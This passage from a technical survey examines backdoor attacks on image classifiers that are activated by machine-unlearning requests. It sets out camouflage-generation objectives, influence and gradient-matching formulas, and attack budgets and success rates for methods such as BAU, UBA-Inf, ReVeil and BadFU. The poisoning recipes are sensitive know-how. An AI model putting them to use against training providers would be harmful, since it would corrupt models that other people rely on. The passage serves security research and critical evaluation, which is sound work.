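The attacker wants this sum to be as negative as possible, so each camouflage sample should have a gradient that opposes the attack's gradient after weighting by $H^{-1}$. In the convention of *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), such a sample has a negative influence score, meaning the model would become more confident in the prediction if the sample were removed. Huang and colleagues use influence to choose their camouflage, and their attacker calculates it on a surrogate model built from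 similar public data.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, as the toy model shows. It predicts the effect of deleting one of the 300 camouflage samples almost perfectly. For 250 deletions at once, it predicts a target probability of 43%, and so no flip, but the true value is 67%. Guo and colleagues unlearn with a closely related update, a single Newton step, which recomputes the curvature on the retained data. For the same deletions, it gives about 75%, which is too high. An attacker who relies on such estimates could misjudge how many deletions the attack needs, and a provider who unlearns this way could leave a somewhat weaker or stronger backdoor than retraining would.

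If the attacker drops $H^{-1}$ from the formula, what remains is a comparison between two gradients, which is much cheaper to compute. If the camouflage gradient points the opposite way from the attack gradient, training on the camouflage undoes some of what training on the poison has achieved. Zhao and colleagues build this directly into the objective for their camouflage. They take an ordinary picture, add the trigger and compute $g_a$, the gradient that would push the model towards the target class. They then compute $g_c$, the gradient for the camouflage version of the same picture with its true label, and adjust the camouflage to minimise

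$$1 + \frac{\langle g_c, g_a \rangle}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The loss ranges from 0, when they point in opposite directions, to 2, when they point in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues use one source picture for both gradients because poisoned samples of other objects would add unrelated content to the comparison.

Di and colleagues instead alter the camouflage pictures so that their combined gradient matches the one that would teach the model the correct label of the picture under attack. For a two-class model with logistic loss, this is equivalent to opposing the gradient that would teach the wrong label, because an input's gradients for the two labels point in exactly opposite directions. With more classes, the two aims can differ.

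Neither method guarantees cancellation throughout training. Ideally, the camouflage gradient would match at every setting of the parameters, but Di and colleagues call that problem intractable and solve it only for the parameters of a model trained with the poison and without the camouflage. The provider's training passes through many other settings. Cosine similarity also ignores the gradients' lengths, so a camouflage sample's gradient may point in the right direction but be too small. Zhao and colleagues add a term that requires the true class to score higher than the target class by a fixed margin, measured on a reference model trained with the trigger and no camouflage.

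### Copies

The exact-unlearning argument also covers duplicated data. In *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker copies a victim's records $D_V$, contributes the copies $D_A$ to the same training set and later requests the deletion of $D_A$. If $D_0$ is the rest of the data, the provider should then deliver

$$A(D_0 \cup D_V),$$

a model that has learned from the very pictures the attacker asked the provider to delete. The attacker tests the model on those pictures, finds that it still seems to know them and accuses the provider of ignoring the request.

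Ye and colleagues conclude that retraining from scratch, the gold standard, fails under such conditions, which seems too harsh. The attacker's test compares the model with $A(D_0)$, which would be the right reference only if the request had covered both sets. Extending the deletion to every identical record would satisfy the test, but it would let one contributor erase another's data. Removing duplicates before training avoids both problems for exact copies, but Ye and colleagues also design altered copies to get past a duplicate filter while producing similar features in the network.

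Leftover poison has a similar effect. In the toy model without camouflage, $p/(p+c)$ equals 1 for any positive $p$, so a single overlooked poisoned sample keeps the backdoor fully active. A real network would need more than one, but leftover poison can still keep the backdoor active. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) reports that full retraining removed only 40.68% of the poison's effect when the owner had identified just part of the poisoned data.

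### Relearning

Certificates also limit relearning. Applying the same training procedure $R$, with the same data and settings, to the unlearned and retrained models cannot widen a certified gap between them, even if the data include the deleted records. Whatever outcome the attacker wants, $R$ produces it from a particular set of starting models. The certificate's inequalities hold for every set of models, including this one. If $R$ is random, averaging over its randomness preserves them.

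This gives relearning tests a numerical limit. Suppose the retrained model, after the further training, recovers a deleted answer with probability 0.20, perhaps because the related material makes the answer easy to guess. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ as before, the unlearned model may recover it with probability at most

$$e^{0.1} \times 0.20 + 0.01 \approx 0.23.$$

A recovery rate of 0.60 would be strong evidence that the unlearning was incomplete, at least by this standard. A rate of 0.27 might be chance, because the standard error is about 0.04 if the researcher estimates the rate from 100 independent runs.

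This argument requires more than similar parameters. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each record has its own weight. Training without a record leaves its weight at exactly zero. An unlearning method that shrinks the weight to a tiny positive number produces a model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the parameters can tell that the record was in the training data. Their definition rules this out by comparing the probabilities of outcomes.

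The limit also assumes that the attacker works only from the unlearned model and fixed data. An attacker who saved the original model before the deletion can use that model too. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) gives the simple example of a model that reveals the sum of its training records. After a record is perfectly deleted, the attacker can subtract the new sum from the old one to recover that record exactly.

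### What the results assume

The result for exact unlearning needs no assumption about the loss or the type of model, and applies to a deep network as much as to a linear one. Certificates for approximate methods are much harder to obtain. Guo and colleagues' proof covers linear models with a convex loss, which has a single lowest point once they add regularisation. Their method takes one Newton step towards the new lowest point and relies on random noise, which they add to the loss during training, to mask the remaining error. They prove that, with suitable bounds on the data and the loss, the gradient left over after removing $m$ of $n$ records together is at most

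$$\frac{4 \gamma m^2 C^2}{\lambda^2 (n - m)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularisation, $C$ limits the size of any record's gradient and $\gamma$ limits how quickly the curvature can change. The bound grows with the square of $m$, so a large batch of camouflage deletions uses up the permitted error quickly. Once the limit is reached, the provider has to retrain from scratch, which attackers can also exploit to drive up costs, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning*.

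Deep networks have non-convex losses with many local minima, and Guo and colleagues list removal from such models as unsupported. They get around this by certifying only a final linear layer on top of a network trained on public data. This allowed more than 10,000 removals before retraining on a collection of scene photographs, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) still works with generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. So no one can supply the $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ that the bounds require for a typical approximate method on a deep network, and the attack may do better or worse than it would against retraining.

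Influence functions have a similar weakness. Koh and Liang derive them by assuming that the loss is strictly convex and that training has fully minimised it, and neither condition holds for most neural networks. They still found the estimates useful on such networks, so an attacker may be able to use them, but this doesn't prove that a particular attack will work.

The attack's success against the retrained model is also an input to the bounds, so they do not show how easily an attacker can find poison that works alone and camouflage that hides it. Di and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is a credible threat, because the attacker can test attempts before submitting one. If each attempt has a one in five chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, and the attacker can submit a successful one. This calculation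 assumes that samples that worked in the attacker's tests will also work in the provider's training run. The provider will use a different random seed and probably different clean data, and may use a different architecture, so the real odds could be much lower.

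## Experiments with backdoors activated by deleting camouflage data

Since 2022, several groups have tested whether an attacker who doesn't run the training can find poisoned samples that work by themselves and camouflage samples that hide them. Attackers in later experiments needed less knowledge of the provider's model, but some had to contribute far more data.

### One chosen picture: *Hidden Poison*

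Di and colleagues presented *Hidden Poison* at a workshop in 2022 and at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Their attacker chooses one image from outside the training set and wants the model to give it a particular wrong label after the camouflage data is deleted, while remaining about as accurate on everything else. The attacker knows the model's architecture and can compute gradients on a trained model, for example because they have the training data.

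The attack is clean-label, and the attacker may change each pixel of an ordinary picture by at most 16 brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Write $x^*$ for the chosen picture, $y_{\text{adv}}$ for the wrong label and $\delta$ for all the changes to the poisoned pictures. The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell\big((x^*, y_{\text{adv}}), \theta(\delta)\big),$$

where $\theta(\delta)$ is the result of training on the clean data and the altered pictures together. Solving this directly would mean retraining the model for every small change to a picture, so Di and colleagues use a shortcut called gradient matching. They train a model on the clean data alone, compute the gradient $g^*$ of its loss on $(x^*, y_{\text{adv}})$ and the gradient $g_i$ for each poisoned picture with its own correct label, and adjust the pictures to minimise

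$$1 - \frac{\langle g^*, \sum_i g_i \rangle}{\|g^*\|\,\big\|\sum_i g_i\big\|}.$$

When this value is low, a training step that fits the poisoned images also pushes the model towards the wrong label for $x^*$. The same procedure produces the camouflage, but it targets the true label of $x^*$.

Di and colleagues tested the attack on three image datasets (CIFAR-10, Imagenette and Imagewoof), using neural networks and support vector machines, an older and simpler kind of classifier. They unlearned mainly by full retraining, but report that the attack also works with amnesiac unlearning. An attempt succeeds only if the poison works and the camouflage hides it. As a hypothetical example, if the poison worked in 80% of runs and the camouflage hid 70% of those cases, the attacker would succeed in 56% of runs. The success rates given earlier for label-flipping camouflage therefore overstate how often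 the whole attack would work.

The attack has a serious limitation because the attacker needs to know the model's architecture and training data. A company that keeps its model private is unlikely to reveal either, although Di and colleagues also tested whether the attack transfers to an unknown architecture. They acknowledge that defences against gradient matching may stop their attack too, but say an attacker could make the poison another way.

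### Gradual activation: BAU

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues published BAU, a black-box attack. It uses the simple kind of camouflage described earlier, pictures that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. By their count, BAU requires training one model from scratch, while the method of Di and colleagues requires three.

The single-picture version of the attack uses noisy copies of the chosen picture. Five copies carry the wrong label and act as poison, while another 15 (10 on CIFAR-10) carry the true label and act as camouflage. These few copies were enough for the attack success rate on near-copies of the picture to rise from 0% to 100% when the camouflage was deleted. Benign accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points.

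The version with a general trigger places a partly transparent white square, four by four pixels, in the bottom right corner of the image. A fainter square is harder to see but requires more poisoned samples. Zhang and colleagues recommend a stronger square for the camouflage than for the poison, although they list only one strength per data set for their experiments. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10, and fully retrained them after each batch of deletions.

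| Data set | Poisoned samples | Camouflage samples | ASR before | ASR after | Benign accuracy before | Benign accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 150 | 4.84% | 93.92% | 98.83% | 98.80% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 100 | 1.90% | 88.95% | 90.25% | 90.09% |
| GTSRB | 300 | 600 | 5.09% | 78.03% | 96.07% | 96.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 100 | 0.45% | 77.66% | 86.83% | 86.95% |

Across the four data sets, the first five of the ten deletion batches raised ASR by 9.61 points on average, and the last five raised it by 71.97 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the final tenth of the deletions doubled ASR from 44.47% to 88.95%. An attacker who spreads out the requests therefore gains little until near the end, and a provider who notices the pattern late may still prevent most of the damage.

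The attack required more samples against SISA, because the attacker has to influence enough sub-models to win the vote. With nine shards on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues needed 1,500 poisoned and 1,000 camouflage samples, compared with 300 and 100 for a single model. On MNIST, they needed 400 poisoned samples for nine shards, compared with 50 for a single model. The average per sub-model was about 167 poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and 44 on MNIST. Each sub-model had only a ninth of the data but needed roughly half to nine tenths as many poisoned samples as the single model, so the number of poisoned samples seems to matter more than their share of the training data, at least in this range.

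This protection lowers the accuracy of the provider's model, which fell from 87.21% to 78.36% on CIFAR-10. Slicing gave little protection. With nine slices instead of one, the trigger attack needed 26.7% more camouflage data on average, and on most data sets it needed no additional poison.

### Camouflage guided by influence: *UBA-Inf*

Huang and colleagues designed *UBA-Inf* (2024) to hide the backdoor with fewer camouflage samples, work against approximate unlearning, and keep working if the provider continues training the model on new data. Its four stages are camouflage generation, trigger injection (uploading the poisoned and camouflage samples), backdoor activation (requesting deletion of the camouflage samples) and backdoor exploitation (using the trigger).

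Huang and colleagues built the surrogate by fine-tuning the last layers of a publicly available network, pretrained on ImageNet, on a reserved tenth of the training set. A real attacker's public data might match the provider's data less closely, so a real attack may be harder than the experiment.

#### How they make the camouflage

The camouflage begins as pictures with the trigger and their correct labels, as in BAU. Huang and colleagues then alter the pixels so that training on these pictures suppresses the backdoor more strongly. For a camouflage sample $z = (x, y)$ and the set of poisoned samples $D_p$, they estimate how a change to the pixels would affect the model's loss on the poison:

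$$I(z, D_p) = -\frac{1}{|D_p|} \sum_{z' \in D_p} \nabla_\theta \ell(z', \theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta).$$

The factor on the right describes how the sample's own training gradient would change if its pixels changed. The rest is the influence estimate from the formal analysis, which converts that into a change in loss on the poisoned samples. To suppress the backdoor, the attacker moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises this loss:

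$$x \leftarrow \Pi\big(x + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(I(z, D_p))\big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is half a brightness level, and $\Pi$ keeps the picture valid and every pixel within two levels of its starting value. After 40 steps, the attacker fine-tunes the surrogate again with the new camouflage and repeats the procedure, for eight rounds in total. The weakness of influence estimates on deep networks matters less here because the attacker needs only a useful direction for each pixel.

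#### Budget and results with exact unlearning

The headline result for CIFAR-10 is 93.26% benign accuracy and 100% ASR after the attacker injects 400 backdoor samples and unlearns 200 camouflage samples. In the detailed tables, however, the attacker used 600 poisoned and 200 camouflage samples, together 1.6% of the training set, and 93.26% was the accuracy before the deletion. After full retraining, accuracy was 93.48% and ASR had risen from 21.94% to 100%. The 400 backdoor samples might well have been enough, since 200 poisoned samples also produced 100% ASR on another network, VGG-16.

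The backdoor was still partly active before the deletion, with an ASR of 21.94%, compared with less than 1% expected from a clean classifier of this accuracy. Camouflage at the advertised ratio of one to four, with 200 camouflage and 800 poisoned samples, left an ASR of 28.95%. With 1,000 camouflage and 200 poisoned samples, the ASR was 2.34%. A provider who does not know the trigger cannot measure these rates directly, so 22% may still be low enough for the attacker to avoid detection.

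Huang and colleagues also ran the attack on MNIST, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With a small patch as the trigger, full retraining raised ASR from 29.42% to 100% on MNIST, from 22.15% to 99.89% on GTSRB and from 16.57% to 92.26% on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was only about 56%, because they trained those models without the usual data augmentation, which varies the training images.

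Three other triggers also worked on CIFAR-10, with attack success rates of about 90% to 92% after deletion. One of them, a clean-label trigger, reached only 5.15% on GTSRB and 28.11% on Tiny-ImageNet. The poison did not work on those two datasets even without camouflage, so deleting the camouflage could not help. Huang and colleagues advise the attacker to choose another trigger in such cases, but an attacker who cannot test on similar data might not know in advance which triggers will fail.

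The budget also depends on the trigger. Huang and colleagues set a general limit of 5% of the training data, but for the clean-label trigger they used 7% on CIFAR-10 and 9% on MNIST. The 1.6% figure therefore applies to one favourable combination.

#### Approximate unlearning

Exact methods activated the backdoor almost completely on CIFAR-10, while approximate methods did so less fully and cost some accuracy.

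| Unlearning method | ASR before | ASR after | Benign accuracy before | Benign accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 21.94% | 100.00% | 93.26% | 93.48% |
| SISA, 3 shards | 12.26% | 99.98% | 90.76% | 90.65% |
| SISA, 5 shards | 17.01% | 99.94% | 88.74% | 88.68% |
| PUMA | 21.94% | 80.44% | 93.26% | 89.50% |
| First-order update | 21.94% | 83.60% | 93.26% | 90.53% |
| Second-order update | 21.94% | 80.86% | 93.26% | 91.12% |

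The attacker used more samples against SISA, with 1,000 poisoned and 500 camouflage samples for five shards. The second-order update multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian before changing the parameters.

Huang and colleagues claim that, in all cases, PUMA and the first-order update raise ASR above 80% and lower accuracy by less than 4 points. Their Tiny-ImageNet results contradict this. ASR reached 71.72% with PUMA and 64.26% with the first-order update, and accuracy fell by about 5.5 points with both.

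The attack's success depends heavily on the unlearning rate. As a control, Huang and colleagues unlearned random clean samples at different rates to find where accuracy began to drop. Below that point, unlearning the camouflage with the first-order update brought ASR to only about 70%, while with PUMA it could stay above 90%. The attacker does not control the rate, so a cautious provider might weaken the attack without knowing about it.

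A provider might also combine the attacker's request with requests from honest users. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding random clean samples to the 200 camouflage samples and unlearning them all together.

| Samples unlearned together | ASR after PUMA | ASR after first-order update |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80.44% | 83.60% |
| 1,000 | 74.83% | 67.71% |
| 2,000 | 72.68% | 53.50% |
| 5,000 | 67.13% | 19.71% |

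With 4,800 additional samples, the first-order update failed to activate the backdoor, and ASR ended slightly below its starting value of 21.94%. Benign accuracy fell to 84.51%, so this is a poor defence, but the result shows that an attack on an approximate method can depend on what other users delete at the same time.

Small batches had less predictable effects. When the provider removed the camouflage in four batches of 50 with the first-order update, ASR rose from 21.94% to 51.45%, fell to 17.15%, then rose to 24.4% and finally 76.99%. With PUMA, ASR was higher after the third batch than after the fourth. In a separate test with full retraining, ASR rose more steadily, to 32.81% after half of the camouflage was removed, 70.59% after 80% and 100% at the end. An attacker who tests the model after each request could easily misjudge how active the backdoor is if the provider uses an approximate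 method.

#### Other surrogates and comparison with BAU

The choice of surrogate made only a moderate difference. Across nine pairings of three surrogates with three victim networks on CIFAR-10, ASR ranged from 16.45% to 28.30% before deletion and from 74.75% to 89.98% after unlearning with PUMA. Camouflage computed on one network can therefore work on another, at least when the attacker has data from the same collection.

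Huang and colleagues also reimplemented the attack by Zhang and colleagues with the same number of samples as their own. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of Zhang's attack was 36.71% before deletion, so its camouflage hid the backdoor less well. Full retraining activated both attacks completely, as the formal argument predicts for poison that works alone, but PUMA raised the ASR of Zhang's attack to only 50.10%. The influence method is therefore better at hiding the backdoor before deletion and at activating it through approximate unlearning.

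The results on MNIST are harder to explain. In Huang and colleagues' test, the older camouflage failed, leaving an ASR of 90.14% before deletion, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 4.84%. The two groups used similar ratios of camouflage to poison (2.5 to 1 and 3 to 1) but different networks, triggers and budgets, so an attacker cannot predict from the ratio alone whether camouflage will work.

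### Continual training and persistence

An ordinary backdoor fades as a provider keeps updating its model on new, clean data. Huang and colleagues argue that deleting camouflage data lets the attacker strengthen the backdoor again later without submitting more poisoned data.

*UBA-Inf* tested this on CIFAR-10 and on Rotated-MNIST, in which the angle of the digits changes from one group of training data to the next. The model first trained on clean samples for 200 epochs (passes through the current data). In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker then injected 400 poisoned samples between epochs 200 and 240. The *UBA-Inf* attacker injected the same number, plus 200 camouflage samples between epochs 200 and 220. From epoch 240 on, all new data were clean.

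The ordinary backdoor fell below 50% ASR after about 20 epochs of clean training. The *UBA-Inf* backdoor faded similarly until the attacker requested deletion of the camouflage data. ASR then rose immediately to a new peak, stayed around 70% to 80%, and dropped below 50% only after about 80 epochs. This is the fourfold improvement that Huang and colleagues claim. They obtained it with two approximate unlearning methods, the first-order update and LIRF, which fine-tunes the model on the forget set with random labels.

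The timings support the fourfold figure better on CIFAR-10 than on Rotated-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, ASR had dropped to 50% by epoch 260, 20 epochs after the injection ended. The corresponding point on Rotated-MNIST was epoch 280, 40 epochs after the injection. If 40 epochs is the right baseline, the backdoor lasted only about twice as long.

The comparison also favours *UBA-Inf* because its attacker acts again after epoch 240, while the ordinary attacker does nothing. An attacker who could keep submitting data might send more poison instead. Still, the experiment shows that a deletion request can revive a fading backdoor when the attacker sends no new data, which would be useful to an attacker if the provider had started to inspect uploads more carefully.

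It is unclear how much of the backdoor's return comes from removing the camouflage and how much from the unlearning update. Random relabelling, for instance, trains the model on triggered pictures with wrong labels, which might directly weaken the association between those pictures and their true classes. Comparing the results with retraining on the remaining data would help separate these effects, but Huang and colleagues assume that the provider in this scenario can no longer access all the old data.

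### No surrogate and no auxiliary data: *ReVeil*

*ReVeil* (2025) removes the surrogate. The attacker adds random noise to pictures with the trigger and submits them with their correct labels:

$$x_m = x + \Delta + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The symbol $\eta$ stands for independent Gaussian noise on every pixel value, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The attacker can prepare everything before the provider chooses a model.

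The noise probably contributes little to the camouflage. The experiments use $\sigma = 0.001$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, that is about a quarter of one brightness level, and saving the picture in an ordinary 8-bit format would remove almost all of it. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 17.70% at this strength and still only 20.55% with noise a hundred times weaker. Noise a hundred times stronger made the camouflage worse, with an ASR of 33.61%. The camouflage therefore seems to depend mainly on a large number of triggered pictures with correct labels, much as in BAU.

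The tests covered CIFAR-10, GTSRB, CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet, with a different network for each dataset. The four triggers were a small checkerboard, a slight warping of the picture, a change in its frequency pattern and a reduction in its colour depth. The tests used a simple form of SISA for unlearning. The results are averages over the four triggers, each from five runs.

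| Data set | ASR without camouflage | ASR before deletion | ASR after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.06% | 17.89% | 99.31% |
| GTSRB | 97.56% | 6.62% | 96.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.65% | 9.24% | 93.75% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95.96% | 11.57% | 95.23% |

After deletion, the attack success rates are close to those of an ordinary backdoor, as expected with exact unlearning. Benign accuracy differed from that of the model without camouflage by about 1.4 points on average, but by about 3.5 points for the warping trigger. *ReVeil* attributes the larger drop to the high share of poison this trigger needs. That explanation seems incomplete, because the model without camouflage has just as much poison. The way SISA splits training may account for some of the difference.

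This simpler method requires the attacker to contribute much more data. It uses five camouflage samples for every poisoned one, because equal numbers still left an ASR of 63.40% for the checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10. That trigger needs poison equal to 1% of the clean data, so the attacker must contribute 6% in total. The warping trigger needs 10% poison and therefore 50% camouflage. With all 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images in the set, the attacker would have to supply 30,000 more, which is over a third of the provider's training data.

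The table lists the CIFAR-10 budgets for the three attacks. All three used exact unlearning, but with different networks and triggers, so the rates can't be used to rank the attacks.

| Attack | Attacker's samples, relative to the clean data | ASR before | ASR after | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAU | 0.8% | 0.45% | 77.66% | None about the model |
| *UBA-Inf*, patch trigger | 1.6% | 21.94% | 100% | Surrogate and related data |
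| *ReVeil*, four triggers | 6% to 60% | 17.89% | 99.31% | None about the model |

*ReVeil* suggests that the attack would also work with approximate unlearning, because such methods aim to imitate retraining. The mixed results for approximate methods in *UBA-Inf* give reason to doubt this.

### One client in a federated system: BadFU

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) moved the attack to federated learning in *Badfu*. In their example, several hospitals train a diagnostic model together without sharing patient records. One hospital plants a backdoor that uses a faint pattern to make the model classify that hospital's X-rays as low-risk, then activates it with a deletion request after training. The low-risk classifications could reduce scrutiny from insurers.

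The malicious client controls only its own data. It holds most of the pictures from the target class and a few from every other class. Lu and colleagues argue that this concentration is realistic when a system has few members, since one hospital may specialise in a particular disease.

Carefully computed camouflage is difficult in this setting. The client receives a new global model in every round, so gradients that cancel the poison in one round may not do so in the next. Lu and colleagues therefore use plain camouflage, as in BAU. If the server combines gradients, one round changes the parameters by

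$$-\eta \left[ \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \nabla L_k + p_1 \big( \nabla L_p + \nabla L_m \big) \right].$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L_k$ is the loss on client $k$'s clean data, and $p_k$ is client $k$'s share of all the data. Client 1 is the attacker, with loss $L_p$ on the poisoned samples and $L_m$ on the camouflage data. The gradients of $L_p$ and $L_m$ partly cancel, and the weight $p_1$, which would be 1/5 with five clients with equal amounts of data, shrinks the remainder.

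Lu and colleagues argue that this averaging makes plain camouflage more effective than it is in central training, where they expect it to be too weak. Poisoned samples all share one label, while the camouflage spreads its effect over many, and the toy model above has the same imbalance. However, Zhang and colleagues had already hidden a backdoor with plain camouflage in central training, so averaging may help but is not always necessary.

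The experiments usually had five clients, each with either a few dominant classes or a random, uneven mix. Lu and colleagues used two small networks on MNIST and two larger, pretrained ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attacker inserted 1,000 poisoned samples on MNIST and 850 on each of the others, about 1.7% of all clients' data. They tried three ways of combining the clients' updates and four ways of unlearning:

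- retraining from scratch, with all clients taking part again;
- FedEraser, which uses stored updates to approximate training without the deleted contribution;
- FedU, in which the requesting client estimates the influence of its deleted data and subtracts it;
- SIFU, which returns to an earlier stage of training, adds noise and then trains further.

They report that BadFU is effective across these settings and that ordinary deletion requests do not activate the backdoor by accident.

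#### What changes for the server

In centralized training, the provider holds the pictures, so it can look for odd marks, compare labels and check whether the records in a deletion request were ever in the training set. A federated server receives only parameters or gradients, so it cannot see that many of a client's pictures have the same mark, and it has to trust what the client says it used and deleted.

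The client may carry out part of the unlearning itself. With FedU, the attacker estimates the influence of the camouflage data and sends the server a correction. Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker follows the protocol, but a dishonest client could presumably exaggerate the correction or send something else. The server has no way to check the client when retraining from scratch either, because the attacker rejoins training with its poisoned samples.

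BadFU also requires the server to delete only selected records and keep the rest of the client's influence. If the server removes everything the client contributed, the poison disappears with the camouflage, and a faithful unlearning method should leave a clean model. A hospital might plausibly withdraw only some patients' data, but much of the work on federated unlearning deals with a client who leaves altogether.

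A federated client can change its local data without anyone's permission, so during training the attacker could stop using the camouflage and let later rounds strengthen the backdoor. The deletion request becomes useful after training has ended, when the attacker has no other way to change the global model.

### Conditions that the experiments share

All five attacks target image classifiers trained on small research data sets: MNIST, whose pictures are 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose pictures are 32 by 32. The results from 2022 to 2024 show what worked on those benchmarks at the time, and the two attacks from 2025 use much the same data. A commercial model may have thousands of times as many training samples. If an attacker had to supply a fixed share of them, 1% of a billion pictures would be ten million, more than most contributors could supply. The SISA results suggest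 that the absolute number of samples the attacker supplies may matter more than their share, so a large data set would offer less protection. None of these experiments varies the size of the data set enough to settle the question.

The researchers also choose the budget, trigger and camouflage ratio separately for each data set. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used six times as much camouflage on GTSRB as on CIFAR-10, with the same amount of poison. A real attacker would have to choose these settings before the provider trains the model and might get only one attempt. An attacker with similar data could test settings beforehand, but would then need to know more than the term "black-box" implies. A fairer test would choose the settings on one data set and network and use them unchanged on others.

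The provider in these experiments also trains on everything the attacker submits and, in most tests, deletes exactly the records requested. A real service might discard some uploads at random, remove near-duplicates or limit how much one contributor can add. Each would change the balance between poison and camouflage, which could make the backdoor visible before the deletion or weak afterwards. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues did test filters that reject suspicious requests, with mixed results.

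If the same account submitted both the poison and the camouflage, a provider could respond to a suspicious deletion request by removing all of that account's data, which would also remove the backdoor. An attacker could use separate accounts, but would then need to keep the provider from linking them.

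## Experiments with correctly labelled data and ordinary deletion requests

Most of the attacks described so far can leave evidence, because the poisoned samples usually have wrong labels and the camouflage samples in the deletion request contain the trigger. An attacker could avoid the wrong labels with a clean-label attack and avoid suspicious requests by deleting only ordinary pictures, but both choices make the attack harder. A correctly labelled poisoned sample teaches the model the trigger only weakly. Deleting an ordinary picture removes nothing that was suppressing a backdoor, so the argument about exact unlearning gives no reason to expect the backdoor to activate.

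### Choosing which ordinary pictures to delete

*Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses no poisoned data. The attacker contributes ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, waits until the provider has trained the model, and then works out which of these pictures to delete and which trigger to use. The attack exploits the way approximate unlearning methods work. A first-order update adds the gradients of the deleted records to the model's parameters, so an attacker who chooses the records partly controls how the parameters change.

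If $D_a$ is the attacker's data and $\theta_u$ stands for the parameters after unlearning, the attacker looks for a forget set $D_f \subseteq D_a$ and a trigger $\Delta$ that minimise

$$\alpha \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big((x,y),\theta_u\big) + \beta \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big((x+\Delta,\,y_t),\theta_u\big) + \gamma\,|D_f|.$$

The sums run over test pictures that the attacker holds. The term weighted by $\alpha$ keeps the model accurate on ordinary pictures, the term weighted by $\beta$ makes the trigger work, and the term weighted by $\gamma$ keeps the request small. A limit on how much $\Delta$ can change each pixel keeps the trigger faint.

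Gradient methods cannot optimize a yes-or-no choice about deleting a record, so Liu and colleagues give each record a number between 0 and 1 and replace the count $|D_f|$ with a smooth approximation. They adjust the trigger and these numbers in turn, then delete the records whose number is above 0.5. A white-box attacker does this on the provider's own model, while a black-box attacker queries that model and trains a surrogate to imitate its outputs.

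Their other attack lets the attacker choose the trigger in advance. The attacker plants a faint pattern in a few pictures of the target class, without changing the labels, and later selects deletions that strengthen it. The pattern alters the middle and high frequencies of a picture, which carry its finer detail, because people are less likely to notice a change there.

The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a first-order update. The model's accuracy before unlearning was 91.0% without poison and 90.8% with 1% poison.

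| Attack | Attacker's share of training data | Share of training data deleted | ASR before | ASR after | ASR after random deletions | Benign accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 10% | 2.1% | Not reported | 72.3% | 1.8% | 87.1% |
| No poison | 30% | 3.5% | Not reported | 84.8% | 2.0% | 83.5% |
| No poison | 50% | 4.1% | Not reported | 92.3% | 1.7% | 78.9% |
| 1% poison | 10% | 1.6% | 37.4% | 58.4% | 31.2% | 86.1% |
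| 1% poison | 30% | 4.1% | 37.4% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 81.2% |
| 1% poison | 50% | 3.9% | 37.4% | 86.3% | 26.7% | 79.4% |

The attack without poison succeeds more often than the one with poison, presumably because the attacker can fit the trigger to the unlearned model. It is less clear how much of its success comes from the deletions, because the random baseline for this attack randomizes both the deleted records and the trigger. The computed trigger might also fool the original model, but Liu and colleagues do not report how often it does, so the ASR gain is unknown.

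The comparison is more informative for the attack with poison, because the trigger stays the same. With half of the training data, the attacker raised ASR by 48.9 points, while deleting the same number of random pictures lowered it by 10.7 points, so the choice of records clearly matters. But the backdoor already worked on more than a third of triggered pictures before the deletion. Liu and colleagues say that the model showed no obvious backdoor behaviour then, which seems to understate the effect, given the model's accuracy of about 91%.

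Retraining from scratch should stop the attack that uses no poison. The retain set contains only ordinary data, so the retrained model has no backdoor to learn, although the trigger might still fool it to some extent. The certificates discussed earlier would also help, because they keep the unlearned model's ASR close to the retrained model's. Better unlearning therefore hinders this attacker, although it helps one who deletes camouflage. Liu and colleagues tested SISA only against the attack with poison, raising the poisoning rate to 3%, and report that the attack still beat random deletion.

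The attack still works when the attacker has some uncertainty about the provider. An attacker with 40% of the training data who knew the unlearning method achieved an ASR of 81% to 88% without poison. When the provider used a different method, ASR was 68% to 78%. ASR also stayed around 75% when ordinary users accounted for 60% of the deleted records. ASR fell further when the attacker didn't know the provider's network. In these black-box tests without poison, it ranged from 22.3% to 64.8%, depending on the surrogate and the provider's network.

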